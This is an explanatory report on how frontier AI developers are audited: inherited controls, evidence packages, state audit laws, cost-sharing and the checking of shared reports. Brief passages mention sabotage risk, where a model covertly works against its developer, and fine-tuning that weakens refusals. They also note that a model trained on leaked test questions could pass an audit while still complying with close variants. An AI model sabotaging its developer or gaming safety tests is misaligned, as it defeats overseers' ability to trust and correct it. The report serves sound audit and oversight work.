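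Partial weights suit a shared control better than an all-or-nothing mark, but a single blended score can hide whether the developer or the supplier is weak. A developer that has done almost nothing might still get a respectable score because its host is excellent. An insurer would learn more from separate results for the developer and the supplier.

### Controls specific to AI

Customers can fully inherit a much smaller share of the controls that concern AI itself. HITRUST's *Shared responsibility for… AI?* classes only 4 of the 44 requirements in its AI security certification, as of late 2025, as fully inheritable and 21 as partially inheritable. The customer remains responsible for the other 19.

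| Class | Number of 44 | HITRUST's example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inheritable | 4 | Restricting access to AI models |
| Partially inheritable | 21 | Logging a system's inputs and outputs |
| Not inheritable | 19 | Designing an application so that people can intervene |

HITRUST wrote this list for companies that build applications on someone else's model. A frontier developer is itself responsible for restricting access to the model, and its customers inherit that control, so it would have to mark the list again from scratch. The 44 requirements also don't cover everything beneath the model. HITRUST's *Mapping to components of the overall AI system* requires the ordinary IT systems to go through a separate assessment, to which the AI certification is attached.

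The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a list of controls that gives model developers their own role. The list has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, including 13 on model security, which covers the protection of weights (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The Alliance provides guidance for five roles: model providers, cloud service providers, application providers, AI customers, and "orchestrated service providers", whose services sit between the model and the application. One company can hold several roles. The developer in the example is a model provider to the hospital and a customer of the cloud host.

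The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is the most useful part for a developer's auditor. Under these guidelines, auditors should evaluate how the developer manages responsibilities inherited from suppliers such as cloud hosts, and review the table that divides duties along the supply chain. They should also obtain outside reports, such as a SOC 2, and confirm that these cover the systems for training, data and deployment. For encryption, they should look for explicit guarantees, such as contract clauses, covering suppliers and customers. Where no guarantee exists, the developer should identify the risk and explain how it monitors and limits it, which amounts to the fifth step above.

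The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) instructs auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits and that someone has assessed how the customer configured the service. Even a good audit of the developer therefore doesn't discharge the duties of the hospital that buys access to the model.

A developer can adopt the whole matrix, which allocates work, without showing that anyone has done the work. Bregkou distinguishes Level 1 entries in the Alliance's public registry, which are self-assessments, from Level 2 entries, which are third-party audits. Only Level 2 could support inheritance, since a Level 1 supplier has only filled in its own questionnaire. The guidelines for model providers also contain some errors, such as an entry on secure file formats for models that instead describes the duties of orchestrated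 service providers. A developer that copied the entry without reading it could end up with a control that no one is responsible for.

### An example with 40 controls

Suppose the auditor and the developer agree that the claim about the weights needs 40 controls. The cloud host operates 12, the host and the developer share 10, and the developer operates the remaining 18.

The host's report carves out 3 of the 12 inherited controls (the door locks, the visitor log and the destruction of old disks) because a data-centre operator runs the building. The report covers the host's part of all 10 shared controls, but the developer has evidence for its own part of only 7. For the other 3, the developer can't show that it switched on encryption at one site, that anyone reviews the host's log-in records, or that it closed the accounts of people who left. The auditor tests all 18 of the developer's own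 controls and finds that they work.

| Operator | Controls needed | Controls with evidence | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host (inherited) | 12 | 9 | 3 carved out of the host's report |
| Host and developer (shared) | 10 | 7 | The developer's part of 3 |
| Developer | 18 | 18 | None |
| Total | 40 | 34 | 6 |

A developer that marked all 22 inherited and shared controls as "covered by our cloud host" would report 40 out of 40. The auditor should report 34 and name the other six, because readers can act on a gap that is named. If the data-centre operator has a sound report of its own, the developer could obtain it and raise the total to 37. The last three controls depend on the developer's own records, which no supplier can provide.

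A developer with evidence for 34 of 40 controls could still have its weights stolen through a single gap, such as a working account held by someone who left on bad terms, so the 85 percent doesn't measure how safe the weights are. The count also depends on what the list covers. If nobody told the auditor about the research cluster, the developer could have evidence for all 40 controls while an older copy of the weights sat unprotected on that cluster.

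The list also needs upkeep. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* suggests asking, for each control, who owns it in normal operation, what evidence shows that it works, and how it will keep working when the system changes. The developer may be unable to answer the last question for an inherited control unless its contract requires the host to announce changes.

### What each kind of supplier can contribute

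A developer can safely inherit a control from a supplier when the control does the same job whatever the developer builds on top of it. For example, a lock keeps strangers out of a server hall whether the disks inside hold model weights or other data. Few controls on a model's behaviour work this way, so suppliers differ considerably in what they can contribute.

| Supplier | What the developer might credit | What it must test itself | When the credit should lapse |
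|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Locks, guards, disposal of disks | Account settings, encryption keys, review of logs | The weights move to a site or service outside the report |
| Data vendor | The vendor's staff checks and handling of files | Whether the delivered data contains errors or planted material | The vendor changes its sources or subcontractors |
| Open-source project | Perhaps an outside review of one named version | Known vulnerabilities, and how the software runs in the developer's systems | The developer installs another version |
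| Maker of a base model | Protection of the maker's own copy; tests of the unmodified model | The behaviour of the modified model with its filters and tools | The developer retrains the model or changes what surrounds it |

Open-source software often has no supplier in the usual sense. Volunteers may have written it without a contract or an audit, so the developer should normally mark the related controls as its own. Similarly, auditors following the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for model providers check whether the developer itself monitors open-source components for vulnerabilities.

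An audit of a data vendor's procedures shows little about any particular delivery. A vendor can vet its staff and encrypt its files and still deliver examples that someone has tampered with. The developer can therefore inherit the vendor's controls on how data is handled, but it still has to inspect the data.

A developer can check precisely whether its copy of a base model matches the provider's. The Alliance's guidelines call for checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file; if the file changes, so does its checksum. The model provider should recalculate them at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands. It should also sign its models cryptographically so that a recipient can verify where they came from. If the checksums match, both companies hold the same weights, so the provider's tests at least concern the model the developer has. The checksums will no longer match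 once the developer trains the model further, but they will still match if the developer only gives the model access to email or the internet.

### Sound parts, unsafe whole

Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, the mistake of judging a company by one of its parts. Inheritance makes all four more likely, because the conclusion then depends on parts that different people examined for different purposes.

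A system built from safe components can still be unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help with it piece by piece across several, or when other software links its actions into a long chain. Conversely, strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low. A developer therefore shouldn't automatically inherit a base model's good or bad results, though to set aside the bad ones it would have to show that its own controls deal with them.

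Configuration drift means changes to the system around a model after the audit. Brundage and colleagues' examples include changes to filters, instructions, tools and search sources, and rules that send some users to another model at certain times of day. Suppliers can also cause drift. If the developer uses a base model through its maker's online service, the maker can update the model overnight, and the developer may learn of the change from its own users. The Alliance's guidelines for AI customers tell auditors to ask how a company maintains its assurance when an upstream provider updates or retrains a model.

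A supplier's report can also have a mismatched boundary, such as one that includes a well-guarded public interface but leaves out the poorly guarded storage behind it. In the 40-control example, the host's report might cover only the service that runs the public product, while researchers keep weights on another of the host's services. The report would then leave out the controls that protect those weights. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

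The fourth error, portfolio blindness, is auditing the most visible system and treating it as typical. Developers keep many versions of their models, and some transfer custom weights to a data centre that a customer controls. The cloud host's locks do not protect the weights there. The customer is now in effect an upstream provider, probably without an audit that the developer could inherit from, and the developer has to mark all 40 controls again for the new site.

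Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives a more general reason why results for separate parts may not describe the whole system. It borrows a comparison with food: a cook can remove one ingredient from a salad but not from a blended soup, and AI supply chains are often closer to soup. In its hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and another firm's model writes a therapeutic reply. The company ends up filing a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Each component might pass its own test, and each supplier sees only the component it provides.

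The example is invented, so it shows how such a failure could happen but is not evidence of how often one does. Neumann and Singh also accept that auditors can examine some components separately, which is enough to justify credit for a data centre's locks. They want audits to cover both the components and their combined effects, because an auditor who tested only the finished system would see the false alarm without knowing which supplier had to fix it. Since auditors would still have to examine the combined effects, inheritance will save less on a complex product than the number of inherited controls suggests.

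### Refusals after fine-tuning

A base model's refusal of dangerous requests is the clearest example of a safeguard that doesn't carry over. Many developers fine-tune another company's model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular job. Fine-tuning alters the weights that refusal depends on, so a developer can't assume that its version will refuse as reliably, even if the maker's auditor found that the original refused almost every dangerous request.

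The developer can make a model less careful without meaning to. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) cites work from 2023 showing that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the new examples are harmless. A hospital's supplier that trains a model on polite medical correspondence could make the model less safe and have no reason to suspect it.

Researchers have since concentrated on very small changes. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on only ten harmful examples to measure how easily so little training could disrupt refusals and whether a different training method could protect them. Ten examples are few enough that a developer might not record the result as a new model. If such protective methods prove reliable, developers will have a better way to fine-tune, but an auditor would still have to test whether the protection had worked on the model being audited.

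That test is hard to design because a refusal is not the same as a safe response. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned on a few samples, scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts in two ways. One method looked for the wording of an explicit refusal, and the other used a separate AI model to judge whether the response was unsafe. The two disagreed on 9,653 responses, or about one in ten. In 92 percent of these, the first method found no explicit refusal but the judge rated the response as safe. The model might, for instance, have changed the subject or produced nonsense.

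An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore have overstated the danger in those cases. In the remaining 8 percent, the response was worded as a refusal but the judge rated it unsafe, and the same auditor would have passed it. The judge also makes mistakes, so someone should read a sample of the cases where the two methods disagree. The researchers also checked that the models still answered harmless questions, because a model that refuses everything would do well on both safety measures but be useless to the hospital.

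Some base models refuse few harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so a developer inherits little protection from them. The same researchers left out one version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, because it refused only 16 to 18 percent of a standard set of harmful requests before any modification. A developer should test the maker's version and its own on the same prompts. Otherwise it can't tell whether fine-tuning weakened the refusals or the original model rarely refused.

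Both 2026 experiments used open models whose weights the researchers could change freely. Results could be better with companies that offer fine-tuning as a service, since they may screen the examples or filter the answers, but they could hardly be good enough to justify skipping the test. In a list of controls for a modified model, refusal of dangerous requests belongs with those the developer operates alone, and the maker's audit can serve as a baseline.

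## Preparing audit evidence that several parties can use

The developer in the example can get credit for its cloud host's locks only because the host's auditor wrote a report that outsiders can use. Assessments of AI systems often produce nothing that outsiders can use as easily. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that the field lacks a clear description of what an assessor evaluated. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, adds that numbers from different firms are hard to compare when each firm invents its own tests.

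Fathom has an interest in the matter because it is the source of a state bill on AI verification, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). But the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, also finds that results are hard to compare without technical standards.

### What the package contains

An evidence package is the set of records that lets a relying party use an audit it did not commission. The table shows an example package, with invented details, for the claim about the weights at roughly the depth of AAL-2.

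| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Only listed staff can copy the weights, every copy leaves a log entry, and a named manager approves exceptions |
| Scope | The main weight store and six named locations, March to June; all other locations excluded |
| Exact version | A checksum for each set of weights; version numbers and dates for the filters, standing instructions and tools around the model |
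| Access given | Logs and approval records, read on company machines; eight interviews; no access to backups |
| Methods | Traced 60 randomly chosen log entries to their approvals; tried to log in with the accounts of 20 people who had left |
| Results | 58 of the 60 entries had an approval; none of the 20 accounts worked |
| Exceptions | Two copies made without approval, which the manager approved afterwards |
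| Assumptions | The logs record every copy; nobody adds a storage location |
| Permitted users | Ten named banks and one insurer, all bound to confidentiality |

The front page should also give the assurance level, the date and the lead auditor's name.

Exact figures let different readers reach different decisions. An insurer may be alarmed by two unapproved copies out of 60, while a hospital may not care. Neither could have made that judgment if the auditor had written only that controls "operated effectively". Similarly, a reader who sees in the scope entry that the audit excluded all other locations can ask the developer whether any exist, and may learn of the research cluster.

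The version entry matters most for the claim that the released model is the one the testers examined. It lists the filters and tools as well as the weights because a checksum of the weights won't reveal a change to the filters or tools. The package also has to record how the testers ran the model. Fathom points out that a model may answer the same prompt differently a second time because of an update, a changed setting or chance. The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a test may require the exact prompts and the scoring rubric, and that the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, can change the result. It adds that such complete documentation is often difficult to achieve. A package for tests of a model's behaviour should still include the exact prompts, the scoring rubric, the settings and the number of runs.

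The exceptions should stay in the evidence package after the developer has fixed them, since they show how the controls performed before anyone was checking. Brundage and colleagues propose giving a developer structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting it influence the conclusions. A short record of the changes the developer requested, and the auditor's reply to each, would let readers judge whether the developer had influenced the conclusions.

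Naming the permitted users protects secrets and limits who can hold the auditor responsible. Fathom says it is almost entirely unresolved who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. An auditor who knows that eleven companies will rely on a report can try to insure against their losses. If anyone may use the report, the auditor doesn't know whose losses to insure against and may write vaguer conclusions as a result.

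### Who sees which layer

Few readers need the whole package, and some of it would be dangerous if misused. For example, a list of every place where weights are stored would help an insurer, but it would also help a thief. Auditors therefore usually prepare the package in three layers.

The public summary states the claim, assurance level, conclusion and serious exceptions. The restricted report, for readers who have agreed to keep it confidential, adds the locations, sampling and full list of exceptions. The raw evidence, such as logs, test questions and interview notes, stays under controlled access, often on the developer's own machines. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and summarised or redacted versions to outsiders.

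The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which will require the largest developers to commission annual audits from 2028, divides the material differently. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to review them on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the full report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may still redact material when they request access. If the state obtains an unredacted report, the Act exempts it from freedom-of-information requests, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to provide one.

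A developer that chooses the redactions could remove mention of the two unapproved copies and leave a report that shows no problems. The Act limits this by allowing redactions only for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and by requiring the developer to describe and justify each one. Relying parties could also ask for a contract term requiring the auditor to sign a statement that nothing redacted would change a reader's view of the conclusion.

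### One report, a repository or a pooled audit

A developer and its relying parties can share a package in several ways, which differ mainly in who controls the scope.

| | Single report | Common repository | Pooled audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A cloud host's SOC 2 report | FedRAMP's approvals of cloud services | Ten banks hire one auditor to examine an AI developer (hypothetical) |
| Who pays | The host | The cloud provider pays its assessor; the government runs the programme | The banks, in agreed shares |
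| Who sets the scope | The host's management, within the accountants' criteria | The government, through its list of required controls | The banks, as far as the developer grants access |
| Who sees the results | Customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Government agencies, with a brief public listing | The banks, and anyone they agree to admit |

A single report is the easiest to arrange because only one company has to decide anything, but that is also its weakness. The host's management can carve the data-centre operator out of the report, and a customer who dislikes that choice can only complain or leave.

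In a repository, a public body sets the requirements before any provider applies, so agencies can compare two cloud services on the same controls. Each agency still decides for itself whether to use a service and must address anything the common list leaves out. Someone also has to run the repository, and no public body yet does this for AI developers. One that did would hold a collection of secrets unusually attractive to attackers.

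In a pooled audit, the people who will rely on the result set its scope. The ten banks could insist on a search of every research cluster, which a developer commissioning its own audit might not suggest. But they have to agree on what to ask and persuade the developer to let their auditor in. Ten small hospitals probably could not do this, though ten large customers might.

### What AI developers have shared so far

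Most sharing among AI developers follows the single-report pattern. In one of the few cases in which outsiders have assessed a developer's whole argument, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model covertly works against its own developer.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work a holistic review. Reviewers trace the reasoning from the evidence to the safety conclusion and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. The Forum says such a review works best when reviewers have enough time and can question the developer repeatedly. This lets a relying party read the developer's case together with an informed criticism of it. But a reviewer who starts from the developer's document may not learn about something it omits. A bank could use METR's review to judge Anthropic's argument about sabotage, but not to decide whether anyone can copy the weights.

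METR's pilot brought Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI into one exercise. If others are to reuse such work, a joint report needs a separate evidence package for each company, because the model versions, access and exceptions will all differ. A summary that averages across the four could hide that one company showed the assessors much less than the others did. Under OpenAI's agreements of November 2026, by contrast, each assessor examines a different question about the same company, so readers have to combine the answers themselves.

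### What the audit laws require

Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Act as broadly following California's and New York's frontier AI laws, except for its audit requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

The audit duty covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, such a company must hire a third party each year to check whether it has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic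 if a model could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage by helping with weapons, committing crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or escaping control.

Because the developer writes the framework, an audit can confirm that the developer kept its promises without showing that the promises were strict enough. The Act requires every framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but lets the developer choose the thresholds.

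The Act only partly covers the two claims in the running example. One of the ten topics is protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The definitions don't explain "unreleased", so a developer might argue that an older set of weights, from a model already on sale, falls outside the audit. The auditor should settle this in writing before starting. No topic mentions checking that the released model is the one the testers examined. However, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new or substantially modified model, and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Releasing a different model under the tested model's results could breach both duties, so an auditor has grounds to check, but a hospital can't assume that the auditor did.

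CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the state Senate's Republican leader, saw nothing in the May 2026 draft to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Later amendments addressed this, but TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. The enacted text requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. The section names no body that decides who is competent. Someone with no relevant experience is probably excluded, but a consultancy that has hired two specialists might qualify.

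California has regulated who may audit AI systems without requiring anyone to be audited. The registry law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is one of the two that the governor signed in September 2026. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registration is not a state endorsement. Auditors must file the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about their methods' accuracy, but they may redact trade secrets.

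The other law requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating independent verification organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's ability to assess risks, its technical staff, its conflicts of interest and its independence. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

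Neither the Illinois list of report contents nor the one in AB 1405 would produce a full evidence package.

| Item in the package | Illinois Act | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Compliance with the framework section | Scope and objectives |
| Exact version | Not listed | Not listed |
| Access given | Nature of the information reviewed | Material gaps in evidence, systems or access |
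| Methods | Methodology | Standards filed with the registry |
| Results | Whether the developer substantially complied; a detailed assessment of internal controls | Results, with the documents needed to support them |
| Exceptions | Material deviations, with explanations and recommendations | Deficiencies, with remedies where appropriate |
| Assumptions | Not listed | Limitations, including matters in scope that nobody assessed |
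| Permitted users | Not listed; the redacted report is public | Not listed; the report goes to the audited company |
| Assurance level | Not listed | Not listed |

California's rule on limitations is better for a relying party than Illinois's because it requires the auditor to name what was in scope but left undone. Illinois has the better rule on publication. Neither state requires the exact model version, which a customer needs to tell whether the conclusion applies to the model it is using. A commissioner can add the version and the assurance level by contract at little cost.

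### Whether one audit could satisfy several authorities

None of the three laws requires an authority to accept an audit just because another authority has accepted it. The Illinois Act comes closest, because it lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. The federal rules must require independent audits on terms substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and must also match the Act on incident reporting and on the catastrophic risks they address. The developer must declare that it is using this option, and failing to meet the federal rules then counts as a violation of the Illinois Act.

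The White House pledge of September 2026 to work with an "auditor or evaluator" would presumably not qualify, because a pledge does not require anyone to undergo an audit. The Act also does not provide for designating another state's law or the EU's. A bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, however, would have recognized some EU requirements. It would have treated a developer with a similar safety protocol as meeting one of the bill's duties if the developer agreed to be bound by requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article behind the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. That clause would have accepted a commitment to follow rules and did not mention an audit report.

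SB 813 directs the California agency to minimise duplicated work by accepting, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. This applies only "for purposes of this section", which covers how the agency selects verification organisations, so it doesn't entitle a developer to use an Illinois audit to meet other Californian duties.

A developer could still commission one piece of work and use it for several reports. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so much of the evidence for Illinois would also bear on Californian law. If the auditor also gave a conclusion on the Californian duties, the work would appear to become a covered audit, and from 2029 the auditor would need to register. The auditor would then have to meet the stricter rule on each point. Illinois forbids any financial interest between the parties.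 California also forbids auditors from auditing their own work, and bars from the team anyone who held a job at the developer in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the matters under audit.

Record-keeping may be the hardest point to reconcile. Illinois lets the developer restrict the auditor from keeping material, while California's AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to keep the documents that support its results for at least 10 years. The developer and auditor might agree on a sealed archive at the developer's premises that only the auditor can open, but it is unclear whether California would treat those records as the auditor's own. AB 1405 is easier for accounting firms to satisfy, because it treats them as meeting its rules on report contents and independence if they follow their profession's standards and cover the required subjects.

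Courts may also come to rely on audits. Under SB 813, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but not conclusive. Earlier versions of the bill would have given certification far more weight, first as a defence to liability and then as a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Either rule would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Because the audit is now not conclusive, a judge can ask what the auditor examined, and a complete evidence package would show this.

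### When sharing saves money

Suppose each relying party could either spend $50,000 on its own review of the developer or rely on a shared audit that costs $1 million in total and spend $5,000 checking that the report fits its needs. These figures are hypothetical.

With *N* relying parties, separate reviews cost $50,000 × *N* and the shared audit costs $1,000,000 + $5,000 × *N*. The two are equal when $45,000 × *N* = $1,000,000, or *N* ≈ 22.2, so the shared audit is cheaper for 23 or more parties.

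| Relying parties | Separate reviews | Shared audit and checks | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500,000 | $1,050,000 | Separate, by $550,000 |
| 22 | $1,100,000 | $1,110,000 | Separate, by $10,000 |
| 23 | $1,150,000 | $1,115,000 | Shared, by $35,000 |
| 100 | $5,000,000 | $1,500,000 | Shared, by $3.5 million |

The break-even point depends a good deal on the assumptions. It rises to 45 parties if the audit costs $2 million, and to 34 if each check costs $20,000. Including the developer's staff time lowers it to 17, assuming that time costs $20,000 for each separate review and $100,000 for the shared audit.

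The comparison also understates the case for sharing, because the shared audit is deeper than the separate reviews. A $50,000 review costs a sixth of the lowest estimate for AAL-1, while $1 million is the starting price of AAL-2. Ten banks that pooled their money would pay $105,000 each, $55,000 more than for a separate review. Assuming, as before, a $5 million loss per bank and a 10 percent chance of a false claim, the extra $55,000 is worth spending if the deeper audit lowers the chance of missing a false claim by more than 11 percentage points.

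Someone still has to pay the initial $1 million for the audit. Once the audit exists, an eleventh bank would want to read it and pay only for a $5,000 check. If every bank waits for others to fund the audit, nobody commissions it. The first ten banks could charge later ones a share of the original cost. If the developer pays, this problem goes away, but the developer then chooses the scope.

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to buy an annual audit, so the banks would need to cover only the cost of adding their own questions. If that added $200,000, sharing would save money if at least five banks took part.

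### Leaked secrets and leaked test questions

Sharing has risks that the calculation leaves out. A restricted report may reveal how a developer trains its models or where its defences are weak, and the permitted readers could include a competitor that is also a customer. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. Such a summary protects the secret, but the auditor also has to verify it, since the software may omit an important entry.

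If test questions leak, a developer could deliberately train a model on them, or collect them by accident with other training text from the internet. The model might then refuse the exact requests in the test but comply with close variants, and every auditor who used the same questions would get a falsely reassuring result. Replacing the questions costs money and makes new results harder to compare with old ones.

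This secrecy conflicts with repeatability, because anyone who wants to repeat a test needs the exact prompts. One compromise is to put the scoring method and a few sample questions in the restricted report and keep the rest under controlled access. A relying party with doubts could then send an expert to rerun some of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors who repeat a developer's tests commonly focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, which would keep the number of exposed questions small. The auditor should also record who has seen which questions, and reserve some that nobody outside the team has seen.

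The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who hold the material. If each holder has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 10 holders, 21 percent with 23 and 63 percent with 100. Separate reviews also carry this risk, since 23 reviewers who each examine the raw evidence are 23 holders. A shared audit can limit access to a single team if the relying parties accept the restricted report and don't each ask for a copy of all the underlying evidence.

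## Checking a shared report before relying on it

A bank that accepts the restricted report without obtaining the raw evidence must still check whether the report supports the decision it has to make. The earlier savings calculation allowed each relying party $5,000 for this. That could pay for six checks if the bank starts with the cheaper ones and stops as soon as it finds a reason not to rely on the report.

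### The checks in order

| Check | Refuse the report if | Ask for more evidence if | Accept it for a narrower purpose if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditor | The named auditor denies signing it or has a stake in the result | Nobody can say who designed the tests | The auditor knows security but not AI: use the security findings only |
| 2. Scope | It addresses a different claim from the one that matters | It doesn't list the locations or versions examined | It covers some of the systems the reader uses |
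| 3. Dates | The period ended before the system in use existed | Months have passed since the period ended | The decision concerns only the period covered |
| 4. Exceptions and carve-outs | An exception defeats the claim and nobody has fixed it | It gives no cause for an exception, or carves out a supplier that matters | The problem lies in a part the reader doesn't use |
| 5. Reader's duties | The reader can't perform a duty that the conclusion assumes | It doesn't list the duties | The reader can perform them for some uses only |
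| 6. Sample done again | The results differ and the auditor can't explain why | The developer refuses access to even a few items | The reader can repeat some findings but not others |

For the first check, the reader should contact the auditor using details from a public register, because a forged report would carry forged contact details. Useful questions are who paid for the audit, who designed the tests and who wrote the first draft. Brown (2026) writes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to be competent, sceptical and independent of the party responsible for what is being audited. Those duties bind only auditors who work under the standard, and an AI evaluator may not. Brown also warns that the firms best placed to test AI systems often lack training in assurance, while firms with that training are often poorly placed to test AI systems.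 An accountant, for example, might trace every log entry correctly but not know whether a statistical signature can distinguish a model from a retrained copy.

A reader can rule out many reports by their scope. The example package in the previous section covers who can copy the weights, so it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know whether the model on sale is the one the testers examined. The hospital isn't a permitted user either. A certificate under ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, is also limited in scope. Brown explains that it shows that a company's management system meets the standard, not how any particular AI system behaves.

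The reader should also check the criteria the auditor used. ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria from recognised bodies are suitable, but most AI audits use criteria written for the particular audit, and somebody has to judge whether those are suitable. Brown describes the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act required of very large online platforms. Auditors could handle questions of procedure, such as whether a platform followed its own policies, but they had few criteria for the behaviour of the algorithms, so each firm built its own from the text of the law. Two audits under the same law, at the same stated level of assurance, could therefore have tested different things.

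The example package covers March to June. A bank deciding in October has no audit evidence for July, August or September, and should at least ask the developer for a signed statement of what has changed.

At the fourth check, gaps in access matter as much as listed exceptions. The example auditor had no access to backups. Buck describes a dilemma in scoring a developer on incomplete evidence. If the assessor makes a best guess, a developer can gain by withholding damaging information. If the assessor assumes the worst, readers can't take the score at face value, and the developer can dismiss it as uninformed. Buck reports that some people at Google DeepMind found one public scorecard less credible after it gave Google a lower score for disclosing little about its security. A relying party has an easier task because it isn't publishing a score. For example, an insurer can raise its premium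 for unexamined backups without claiming that they are unsafe.

The fifth check is for work the auditor assumed somebody else would do. If a bank keeps a customised copy of the weights in its own data centre, the report may assume that the bank guards it. A bank that can't guard its copy should not apply the report to it.

As a last check, the reader asks to repeat a small part of the work, such as retracing ten of the 60 log entries. How much this establishes depends on the sample size and on whether the records are true.

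### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose an auditor picks 59 entries at random from a log of several thousand and finds a proper approval behind each. If 5 percent of the entries in the log lacked approval, each pick would have a 95 percent chance of being sound, and the chance of 59 sound picks in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 percent. That chance would be even lower if more entries lacked approval. Statisticians would therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the entries lack approval. With 58 entries the chance is 5.1 percent, which is slightly too high for 95 percent confidence.

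To have 95 percent confidence that the defect rate is below *r*, the auditor needs to check at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *r*) items and find no defects.

| Defect rate to rule out | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 299 |

The example package does not meet the 5 percent threshold. Its auditor traced 60 entries and found two without approval, so the true rate could be as high as about 10 percent at the same confidence. With two defects, the auditor would have needed to trace 124 entries to rule out 5 percent. None of the 20 former staff accounts worked, but that only rules out a rate of working accounts above about 14 percent, unless those 20 covered everyone who had left.

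Random samples are also poor at finding rare events. If the log records 1,000 copies and one was a theft, a random sample of 59 has a 5.9 percent chance of including it. An auditor worried about theft should therefore also pick some entries deliberately, such as every copy made at night or sent outside the company.

### When the records are false

The calculation assumes that the log is complete and that each entry is true. An attack on LiteLLM, a company whose open-source software routes requests to AI models, shows how an intruder can create false records that would pass a sample check. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how attackers published a malicious version of the software through the company's own release system on October 21, 2026. The system required one person to start a release and another to approve it, but the attackers had stolen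 access tokens from several staff and used a different person's token for each step.

An auditor who later sampled that release would have found two authorised identities and a valid approval. A sample of 59 such releases would have shown no errors, but the resulting confidence figure would have applied only to the paperwork. However, the attackers used an owner's token to switch off restrictions on the release system's code, and someone reviewing changes to settings might have noticed that.

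For the claim about the weights, a direct test has to start from something other than the access log:

- Try to copy the weights without approval, by several routes, and see whether the system blocks the attempt and records it.
- Search the storage for files whose checksums match the weights, then look for a log entry for each. Working from the log to the approvals can never reveal a copy that nobody logged.
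- Compare the log with records that the developer can't edit, such as the cloud host's figures for data leaving its network.
- Ask the manager and the engineers separately about particular approvals.

The checksum search would find the older weights on the research cluster only if it covered that cluster and the auditor had the checksum for that version. None of these tests yields a neat percentage, because an auditor's attempts are not a random sample of a thief's options, and ten failed attempts show only that those ten routes were closed that day.

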